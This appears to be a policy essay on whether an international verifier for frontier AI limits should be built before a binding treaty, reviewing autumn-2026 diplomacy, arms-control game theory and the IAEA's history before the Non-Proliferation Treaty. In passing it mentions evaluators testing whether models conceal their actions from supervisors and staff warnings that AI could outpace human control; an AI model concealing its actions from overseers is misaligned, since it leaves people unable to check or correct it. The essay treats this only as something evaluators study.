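# Should the verifying institution come before the binding AI agreement?

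## The question, the terms and the state of AI diplomacy in late 2026

States that agree to limit a dangerous technology usually want a way to check on one another. They can set up a body to do the checking before they agree on the limits, or they can create it through the agreement itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, began work in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, created the body whose inspectors check for chemical weapons.

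Governments are starting to face the same choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. A limit might be a cap on the computing power used to train a single model, or a halt to research in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Either order has a weakness. A verifying body set up before any limits exist may spend years with nothing to check, while governments point to it as proof that they are acting. A treaty agreed before anyone has worked out how to check compliance may contain promises that nobody can police, or wary governments may refuse to sign it because it can't be verified. Several governments already run technical institutes that test AI models, so the practical question is whether those institutes could grow into an international inspectorate, and what could go wrong if governments tried.

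### Terms

*Verification* means establishing whether a party is keeping a specific commitment, with evidence that the other parties can accept. If an agreement barred developers from training any model with more than a stated amount of computation, someone would have to find out how much each developer used and convince a rival government that the finding was correct. Beijing would probably not accept an American agency's word about an American company, even if the agency had done careful work.

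*Evaluation* means testing what an AI model can do or how it behaves, whether or not any commitment exists. An evaluator might measure how well a model breaks into computer networks, or whether it conceals its actions from the people supervising it. The results can help verify a commitment about a model's abilities, such as a promise not to release models above a certain level of hacking skill. They are of little help in verifying a ceiling on computation, because a developer could exceed the ceiling with a model that passes every test, and evaluators cannot test a model whose existence the developer has kept secret.

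A *binding agreement* is an international agreement that legally limits what its parties may do. This definition excludes declarations and pledges, which have no legal force. It also excludes the statute that founds an international organisation, although lawyers would call that binding. A government that ratifies such a statute takes on duties, such as paying its share of the budget, but can continue the activity that worries other governments. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and went on testing nuclear weapons.

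This distinction matters because almost every international organisation rests on a treaty of some kind, so without it one could always say that the treaty came first. The hard step is getting governments to accept limits on their own conduct, and the question is whether a working technical body makes that step easier. The distinction blurs a little in practice, because the agency's founding statute included a small limit on conduct. A state that obtained nuclear material through the agency had to accept inspection of that material.

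The *verifier* is the body that carries out verification, whatever its legal form. It could be an organisation with its own inspectors, a joint commission of two rival states, or a group of national laboratories whose findings the parties have agreed to accept. *Body first* means that a technical body is already working before states conclude the binding agreement that later relies on it. *Treaty first* means that states conclude the binding agreement first, and the agreement either creates its own verifier or provides for none. A case can be identified as body first only once a binding agreement has come to rely on the body. Until then there is at most a *proto-agency*, an existing body or network that could later take on the tasks of an international verifier.

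The candidates for that role in AI are the AI safety institutes. An *AI safety institute* is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Britain, for example, founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Staff at these institutes test models, often by arrangement with the company that built them, and research better ways to test. Several institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their work is evaluation, and none of them has the job of establishing, to the satisfaction of other governments, whether a state is keeping a promise.

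### Diplomacy from September to December 2026

Governments issued or proposed several international texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. As of 5 December, none is a binding agreement and none appoints a verifier. The texts differ considerably in who supports them and in how close those supporters come to asking for a verifier.

#### The Call for Control

The nearest is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which went online on 21 September, the day before the leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly began. Its 22 signers come from the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both the president and the prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.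 The United States and China, home to most of the companies that build frontier models, are not on the posted list, and neither are Britain, France, Japan or India. Other leaders can still endorse the text.

The signers want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to "trusted evaluation". Their more ambitious request is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution would set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

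Taken literally, the Call proposes only to explore a body without a treaty. It sets no limit on what states may do, so it gives the institution no particular promise to verify. "Enable" is also vague, since it could cover an organisation with its own inspectors or one that merely writes down the methods governments use to check each other. Convening states at capability thresholds is easier to picture, because it mainly requires someone to measure what models can do, which the safety institutes already attempt.

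#### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, the leaders of nine states and the heads of nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Five of the nine states had also backed the Call for Control, so the main additions were Britain, France and Japan, along with two of the leading American developers. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

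The signers present their text as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Call for Control and a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, from which they cite no decision. Their additions mostly concern evaluation. They commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and name the Network as a place to make methods and results more comparable. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to build in ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use.

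The signers of the declaration mention verification once, in a list of matters on which they want "tangible and immediate results", and do not say later who would do it. In the passages on compliance, they assign oversight to "competent national authorities", assisted by independent third-party evaluators. They promise to support outside evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can keep its present arrangements if it prefers them. They also say they will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The declaration is useful to the institutes because heads of government have now endorsed the Network's work by name, but it gives the institutes no new right of access.

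#### The United States and China

An agreement on frontier AI that left out Washington and Beijing would miss most of what it was meant to cover. The two governments have been talking separately from the signers in Paris. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Presidents Trump and Xi made the arrangement more formal at a summit in Washington later that month. According to the White House account, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), there will be a dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term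 for AI.) The one-page Chinese readout confirmed both the channel and the November date, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Neither side has said much about how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count, and little had changed by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The most detailed agenda came from the Chinese side, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). It was published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, which spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators. The article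 listed a shared classification of risks, so that both sides mean the same thing by a "major" one, and rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, and with what information. It also called for some consequence for a government that fails to report.

A duty to report incidents would need verification, unlike a hotline that either side may use when it likes. Verifying it would mean finding incidents that the other side had kept quiet about, inside companies and perhaps military laboratories. Nothing public suggests that the two governments have agreed to such a duty.

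US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more modest prediction. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a natural task for both countries' institutes, though he did not assign it to them.

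It is unclear whether the November round took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was not a working session of officials. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next dialogue as due that month. The leaders agreed on little of substance in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails", then added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) observed.

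One point from Shenzhen does resemble a limit on conduct. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But this is one official's account in a television interview, with no published text to support it, and the promise would be very hard to verify. To tell whether a person really made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation, foreign inspectors would have to examine software and procedures deep inside a military command, where no government is likely to admit them.

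The two governments also disagree about where any verifier would belong. China's foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, although Xi's name is not on the Call for Control, which asks UN members for an institution. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The United States would therefore oppose a UN verifier from the start, at least under this president.

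#### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring everyone into the same talks through the G20, whose members include both the United States and China and whose presidency it holds in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first said in September that he would use the presidency to seek a global AI agreement, and he named the expertise of the AI Security Institute as one reason Britain could be an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and proposed four guardrails, which EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists as human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. Burnham is asking other governments for support, but none has agreed to the compact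 so far.

Accounts of the plan don't make clear how far the checks would go. "Independent safety checks" sounds like evaluation, which the institute could do with access to a finished model. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), instead uses the phrase "independent verification of development", which would presumably require inspecting training runs while they are under way. A compact based on evaluation would extend what the institutes already do, while one based on verifying development would require a kind of access that no government has yet offered to outsiders.

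Burnham built his case for this plan on a letter from the institute's staff, who wrote that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". The institute is also due to set out standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. A national technical body is therefore drafting terms before any agreement exists, which is the closest current AI diplomacy comes to putting the institution before the agreement. However, the institute is British, and it is writing standards, not carrying out inspections.

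The Manchester summit will not take place until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), and Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. Britain is also asking other states for safeguards that it has not yet put into a dedicated law at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers intend to seek the international agreement before they legislate domestically, despite pressure from Parliament.

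Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London think tank, argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction become too serious. If they are right, negotiators have little control over when a binding agreement becomes possible, but they have some control over how much of a verifier exists by then.

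## Theoretical arguments for each order

A government that restrains its own AI developers while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. A working verifier could ease that fear, but it would need a legal right to inspect, which usually comes from an agreement. Much of the disagreement is about whether setting up the verifier first would make that agreement more or less likely.

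### States sign what they can check

An example with invented numbers shows how much checking is enough. Two states agree to hold back, and mutual restraint is worth 3 to each. A state that cheats gets 5 if it goes undetected, because it pulls ahead, and 1 if it is caught, because the agreement collapses and the race resumes. If p is the probability of detection, cheating is worth 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p on average. Complying is the best choice when 3 is at least 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 0.5. At that level of detection, neither state has to trust the other's intentions.

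The threshold for p rises with the payoff from undetected cheating. If that payoff is 9, perhaps because the first state to build a very powerful system keeps its lead permanently, p must reach 0.75. A verifier that is good enough to enforce a modest limit may therefore fail to deter cheating on a strict one.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse a fuller version of this problem. In their model, one state may arm, while another monitors it and offers it a better settlement of their disputes as long as it appears to comply. A deal can last only if monitoring reaches a minimum level, which they call the transparency requirement. This requirement is higher when a state can arm quickly or gain a lot by arming, and it is harder to meet when the forbidden activity resembles a civilian one. However, monitoring never has to be perfect, because a state that does better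 under the deal than without it already has something to lose by breaking it.

Cold War history gives this argument some support. A proposed freeze on strategic weapons failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of similar talks a few years later to better satellite surveillance. But the superpowers owned those satellites and monitored each other without an international body. The episode is therefore evidence for having the means of verification before signing an agreement, but it provides little evidence about who should own them.

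*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that effective verification could be a catalyst for agreements, though it also lists substantial political will among the requirements for verification. Sceptics focus on this need for political will. Gleason (2024) reviewed past efforts to control weapons in space and found that verification often took the blame when political and strategic disputes had done more to stall the talks. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce it.

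The illustration shows why they may be right. Suppose one state expects to win an open race and values that outcome at 4. It will not accept restraint worth 3, even if p is 1, so better inspection would not change its decision. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, raises this worry about AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, but a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason to stop.

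### Methods take years and crises do not wait

Even willing governments would need verification methods that work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear arms control, where monitors can take physical measurements and trained experts can validate them against objective standards. It finds no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand, but have not yet produced evidence that AI experts would all accept as conclusive.

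That complaint is about predicting what a model will do. Checking the hardware developers use is closer to nuclear inspection, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about it. He thinks governments could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control managed successfully, provided they prepare in two ways. They would need secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. They would also need an initial, incomplete verification system with enough authority and precedent that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

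Timing matters because the political will for an agreement may arrive suddenly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that brought deep and fairly quick cooperation, even among rivals. It adds that, even then, states might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance. If a crisis gives negotiators a few months and verification methods take several years to develop, governments that have not prepared will either miss the chance or sign an agreement they cannot verify.

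*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, a 2025 proposal, considers a single American project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. It recommends that the US government also set up a dedicated verification project early, so that the country could later switch from racing to an international delay. The verification project would develop new monitoring technology and adapt older methods, such as on-site inspection and remote sensing.

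None of this quite makes the case for an international body. National laboratories can develop sensors, and the proposed American project is itself national, with foreign collaboration as an extra. Researchers who start before a limit is chosen may also prepare for the wrong one. A team could spend five years learning to measure the computation used in training, only for governments to agree to restrict military use. Baker's incomplete verification system is the better argument for an institution, since no laboratory can produce authority and precedent. But someone has to grant that authority, and the question remains why a government would do so before it had promised anything.

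### Experts can give governments a shared view of the facts

Governments might grant it once they saw the problem in the same way. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on expert networks, used the term *epistemic communities* for groups of professionals who could bring this about. Their members have recognised expertise in a field and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

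Haas describes how such a group gains influence. Leaders facing a problem they don't understand look for people who can interpret it. The experts explain which actions lead to which results, and officials use this to work out their country's interests. Some of the experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, so their view of the problem outlasts the initial alarm. When leaders in several countries rely on the same community, their policies tend to converge.

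Joint technical work on AI could help form a community of this kind. For verification, its shared standards of evidence would probably matter most. The experts might also help create demand for an agreement. Haas notes that leaders often seek advice only after a shock, but that experts' own findings sometimes provide the shock. Burnham treats the letter from the British institute's staff as something like such a shock.

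Arms control itself provides a precedent. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) found that an American community of experts played a key role in creating the shared international idea of nuclear arms control. He also found that the community consisted of several factions with common ground against their rivals, so experts may not need to agree on everything. But this was a national community whose ideas spread abroad, and its influence did not depend on a standing international body.

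Haas cautioned that the distribution of power still strongly affects whether states follow experts' advice, and that politics tends to decide when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps. One study in the same journal issue found that expert agreement had shaped policy only in areas away from the main political fights, and frontier AI is now in the middle of such a fight. The research is also narrow, which makes it a weak basis for estimating how often experts fail. Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most studies had looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time.

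### An obligation gives the verifier something to do

One argument for negotiating the treaty first is that a government cannot sensibly decide what powers an inspectorate should have until it knows which promise the inspectors will check and what it will get in return. This reasoning draws on a broader theory of why states create institutions. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats institutions as negotiated responses to particular problems. On this view, states create them to advance their own goals, and fight over their design because it affects who gains.

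Access is the hardest thing for a verifying institution to obtain without an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state accepts monitoring only as part of a bargain that gives it something in return for its restraint, because monitoring has drawbacks for the state and, without a bargain, no benefits. This suggests that an AI verification body created before an agreement would see the facilities that governments and companies didn't mind showing, and would learn little about the rest.

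An early verifying body could still practise. Volunteers could offer their data centres for trial inspections, and engineers could test instruments on mock facilities that contain no secrets. The model takes the available monitoring methods as given, so it is not an argument against developing better ones. But the body would have no experience of inspecting a host with something to hide.

Koremenos and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that are easily confused in AI. States may be unsure what others are doing, or unsure how the world works, including what their own actions will lead to. Both are reasons to give tasks to a central organisation. But states can pool scientific knowledge without first limiting anyone's conduct, as they do with research in Antarctica, while they can't check compliance until there are rules to comply with. This is roughly the difference between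 evaluation and verification, so a body that studies what AI models can do has a clear purpose without a treaty, but an inspectorate doesn't.

Funding is a weaker argument for putting the treaty first. A verifying body set up before the treaty can't cite a treaty obligation when it asks governments for money, and it may lose funding when budgets tighten. But Coe and Vaynman consider the cost of inspectors and equipment typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict. A few interested governments could probably pay for the preparatory work.

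A wrong design would be harder to fix than a small budget. Koremenos and colleagues point out that states cannot quickly reshape an institution when power shifts. Their example is Germany and Japan, which still had modest roles in the UN decades after its founders kept them off the Security Council. A verifier whose founders had left out a leading AI power might likewise find it hard to win that power over later. States also worry that an international agency will expand its authority over time, and a verifier with no defined task would invite that worry.

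Even if a verifying body already exists, governments might not use it. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the specialist agency for intellectual property, but the countries that produced most patents moved the issue to the World Trade Organization because it was better at enforcement. Supporters of an early AI body can answer that the World Trade Organization grew out of an older trade arrangement, whose regular meetings helped governments plan the larger one. They can also point out that states often choose rules partly because they are easy to monitor. Negotiators will have to guess which rules those are if nobody has studied monitoring before the talks begin.

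### A body can take the place of a commitment

More troublingly, governments might found a body to avoid a treaty. In *Hostage to Norms*, Dimitrov (2005) studied the UN Forum on Forests, which all states joined although efforts at a common forest policy had failed. He argues that governments feel bound to keep cooperating on the environment, or at least to be seen doing so, even after an initiative has failed. This can produce a hollow institution. Sometimes, he argues, states go further and design a "decoy" to pre-empt real governance.

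Creating the verifying institution first could delay a binding AI agreement. A government under pressure to limit frontier development could help found an international testing body, fund it modestly and ask critics to wait for its findings. Even if the staff did excellent work, ministers could use each report as another reason to postpone a decision. Companies could also cite their cooperation with the body as proof that binding limits were unnecessary.

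If the forum on forests was created because governments could not agree, it did not cause their disagreement, and without it there might have been neither an institution nor a treaty. To show that a body displaced a commitment, we need reason to think that governments would otherwise have made it. Treaties can be hollow too, if nobody can check their promises. A technical body could at least leave behind tested methods and trained staff, which a forum for discussion could not. I would still take seriously the danger of an institution displacing a commitment in AI, where several governments want credit for safety and few want limits on their own companies.

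### Monitoring may reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that more monitoring often isn't good for an agreement, because the access that reassures one state may expose the other. For example, inspectors looking for banned weapons at a military base also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman's model therefore includes a second condition, the security requirement, under which monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

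A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements. In the earlier illustration, the probability of detection had to be at least 0.5. If any inspection regime with a detection probability above 0.4 would expose too many secrets, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer restraint to a race. If a new method raised the safe maximum to 0.6, they could agree on any level between 0.5 and 0.6.

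This trade-off can make inspection fail even when the inspected state is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after his weapons programmes had stopped because he feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors must look and what else they will see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban that allows production but forbids turning the material into weapons. Production is slow, hard to disguise and happens in a few large plants. Building a weapon is quick, needs little space and could happen at many military bases, so checking a ban on it would require far more intrusion. An AI agreement would presumably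 face the same problem, and a limit that inspectors could check at a few civilian data centres would be easier to accept than one that required access to military laboratories.

#### What early technical work could change

The 2021 article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* says that small satellites and AI can both improve the monitoring of agreements, but warns that the same information may give the watching state a military advantage. Better monitoring technology can therefore make a deal harder to reach. An agreement needs technology that shows whether the parties are complying and reveals little else.

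Negotiators found a verification arrangement that both sides could accept for the 1987 treaty eliminating American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round, they suggested intrusive inspection at a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both sides judged the arrangement good enough.

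This is the best evidence that technical work can ease the trade-off, though it poorly fits the strict version of putting the verifying body first, because the sensor's designers knew which missiles the treaty would ban. Engineers also could not have made the decision that, according to Coe and Vaynman, largely produced the change on the Soviet side. Political leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with real secrets.

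Baker calls for privacy-preserving checks on AI hardware, which have the same aim as the missile sensor. Research on these checks could begin before a treaty, because under many possible rules they would predictably need to hide model designs and customers' data.

An early body might also help by earning states' trust. Coe and Vaynman note that a trusted third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying, which in principle removes the trade-off. In practice, the inspected state has to believe that the third party is impartial and that the rival's spies have not penetrated it, as the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspections in Iraq. A body that started early could build such trust through years of careful conduct, though the benefit would be much smaller if one group of allies had founded and staffed it.

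### What an early start is worth

Suppose that negotiating an agreement takes 3 years and building its verifier takes 4. Doing one after the other, in either order, would produce a verified agreement in year 7. Starting both at once would produce it in year 4, 3 years sooner.

The early start has a price. Let C be the cost of building the verifier, B the value of each year of verified agreement, and q the probability that an agreement comes at all. Under treaty first, governments pay C only if they reach an agreement. If they start early, they pay it regardless and waste it with probability 1 − q. In return they get three extra years, worth 3B, with probability q. The early start pays when 3qB is greater than (1 − q)C, which rearranges to

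q > C / (C + 3B).

When C equals B, the threshold is 0.25, so governments should start early even if they think an agreement is fairly unlikely. If building costs a tenth of B, which might be true if inspection is as cheap as Coe and Vaynman believe, the threshold falls to about 0.03.

Two earlier objections weaken this result. If the early body had only an even chance of suiting the eventual treaty, and governments otherwise had to build another from scratch, the threshold would double to 0.5 when C equals B. The calculation also counts only verified years, so the three years gained would be worth less if states would mostly keep their promises while the inspectors were getting ready.

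The larger problem is that q may depend on the body itself. If any agreement lasts until year 17, treaty first gives 10 verified years and the early start gives 13. If C still equals B, then in units of B, treaty first is worth 9 times its probability of agreement, and the early start is worth 13 times its own probability, minus 1.

| Probability under treaty first | Probability with an early start | Value of treaty first | Value of an early start |
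|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 4.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 3.60 | 2.90 |

In the first row, the chance of an agreement is 0.20, which is too low to justify the expense of starting early. Starting early would be worthwhile if the body raised that chance to 0.25 by showing wary governments that checking was feasible. In the last two rows, the chance is 0.40 without an early start. Starting early is clearly better if the body leaves that chance unchanged, but it does more harm than good if the body lowers the chance to 0.30 by giving governments an excuse to delay. The break-even point is about 0.35. If the body cost only a tenth as much, the break-even point would be about 0.31.

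## Case histories: nuclear inspectors and seismologists who came before the treaty

In two cases from nuclear arms control, technical work began years before the treaty that came to rely on it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (the Agency) had been visiting reactors for several years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly expanded their job. Seismologists spent twenty years designing a global system to detect nuclear tests before states signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force. Both cases offer some evidence on whether setting up a body early changes the chance of an agreement.

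### How the Agency found work before the treaty

The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada first publicly proposed nuclear inspection in November 1945, soon after the first atomic bombs, according to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007). They offered to exchange basic scientific literature on atomic energy, but only once states could devise acceptable, reciprocal controls. *Safeguards* now means the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

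President Eisenhower proposed the Agency in December 1953, hoping it would help reverse the arms race. Under his plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would hand over fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a nuclear explosion possible, until neither had enough for a knock-out blow. Later the Agency would monitor a freeze on making more. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the Agency, and that none of them was likely soon when it began work in 1957.

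The International Atomic Energy Agency survived because its founders gave it work besides inspection. If inspection had been its only task, it would have had nothing to do. States approved its Statute in October 1956 and brought it into force in July 1957. Grumm, a former head of safeguards at the Agency, explains that it combined two tasks, promoting nuclear energy and safeguarding it. Promotion meant training, technical advice and help with research reactors, which gave countries with no interest in policing others a reason to join. Combining the two tasks also created a lasting tension, since the same organisation was supposed to spread a technology and watch over it.

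Under the Statute, the Agency could inspect more than the material that states obtained through it. It could take over inspection under a deal between two states if they asked, and it could inspect a state's own nuclear activities at that state's request. Joining the Agency did not by itself require a member to open its plants to inspectors.

Most of the Agency's early inspection work came from deals between states. The United States had exported nuclear technology under agreements that gave it the right to control how buyers used the technology. In the early 1960s it slowly began to transfer those rights to the Agency, and Grumm notes that most other exporting countries soon did the same. Inspectors from an international organisation were now checking nuclear plants in many countries, which he considers unprecedented in international relations.

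The Agency's early inspections partly answer the objection, drawn from Coe and Vaynman's model, that states won't admit inspectors without a bargain. The first host states had made no arms control agreement, but they did get reactors and fuel in return. A verifying body can apparently gain real access before a treaty if someone else offers states something in exchange, though its inspectors will see only what that bargain covers.

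The Agency wrote its rules in stages. Its main safeguards document from 1961 was INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular"). The Agency replaced it with INFCIRC/66, which it developed between 1965 and 1968, according to *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training page from the American national laboratory PNNL. The 1961 rules applied only to small reactors. By 1968 the rules also covered large reactors, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, and plants that make new fuel.

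The Soviet Union opposed the 1961 system but changed its position in 1963, so the two superpowers were already cooperating on safeguards when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Agency's conduct may have reassured Moscow, but it is at least as likely that Soviet leaders had become more worried about who would get the bomb next, especially West Germany.

The main weakness of these early arrangements was their limited coverage. An agreement under INFCIRC/66 applied to particular plants, equipment or material, so a country could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and run another that they never saw. India, a founding member of the Agency, exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Grumm points out that the material in it had not been under Agency safeguards. Inspectors therefore had no right to check it.

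### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty inherited and what it changed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on terms it negotiates with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* quotes the article, which refers to the Agency's Statute and to "the Agency's safeguards system". The drafters therefore named an institution that was already operating.

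The IAEA's existing agreements had never been meant to cover a whole country, so they could not simply be reused. The Agency's Board of Governors approved a new model, INFCIRC/153, in 1971, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). Paragraph 2 of *INFCIRC/153* gives the Agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, wherever the state has control.

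| | Agreement before the treaty (INFCIRC/66) | Agreement under the treaty (INFCIRC/153) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reason for accepting inspection | The state wanted imported plant or material | The state had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons |
| Coverage | Particular plants, equipment and material | All nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Forbidden use | Any military purpose | Nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives |
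| Routine access | Broad access to covered plants | Agreed "strategic points" within plants |

The Agency already had a legal form that governments recognised, a board, a budget, and staff who knew how to check a plant's records against the nuclear material it held. It could therefore finish the new model about a year after the treaty entered into force in March 1970. An organisation that still had to find a headquarters and hire its first inspectors would surely have taken longer.

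Some of what carried over from before the treaty was less helpful. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) traces the "facility-level concept", in which inspectors plan their work plant by plant, to the original design of the system. A treaty that covered whole countries required inspectors to ask more broadly whether everything a state was doing fitted together, and a "state-level concept" is the last of the five milestones the paper describes. The weakness of the older approach became clear after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme while the Agency was regularly checking its declared material.

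Negotiators share the blame for that, because they had restricted routine inspections to agreed points. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries wanted to limit the intrusion because they were about to open large civilian industries to inspectors, while the nuclear-armed states had no such duty. The treaty greatly widened the range of material the Agency covered, but inspectors lost some freedom of movement inside the plants.

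Euratom, a nuclear community of six West European countries, also complicated the negotiations over Article III. It already had its own inspectors, and its members did not want the Agency to displace those inspectors. The drafters eventually allowed states to conclude safeguards agreements jointly, and in 1973 the Agency and Euratom agreed on how to divide the work. Negotiations may therefore take longer when two verifiers already exist, even though having one in place early can save time.

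The treaty required each state to conclude its own inspection agreement, so inspectors did not arrive everywhere at once. Hiroshima for Peace counts eight parties without nuclear weapons, including Palestine, that still had not done so in September 2021. Even where an agreement exists, inspectors need the host's cooperation, as the Agency's later difficulties in Iran show.

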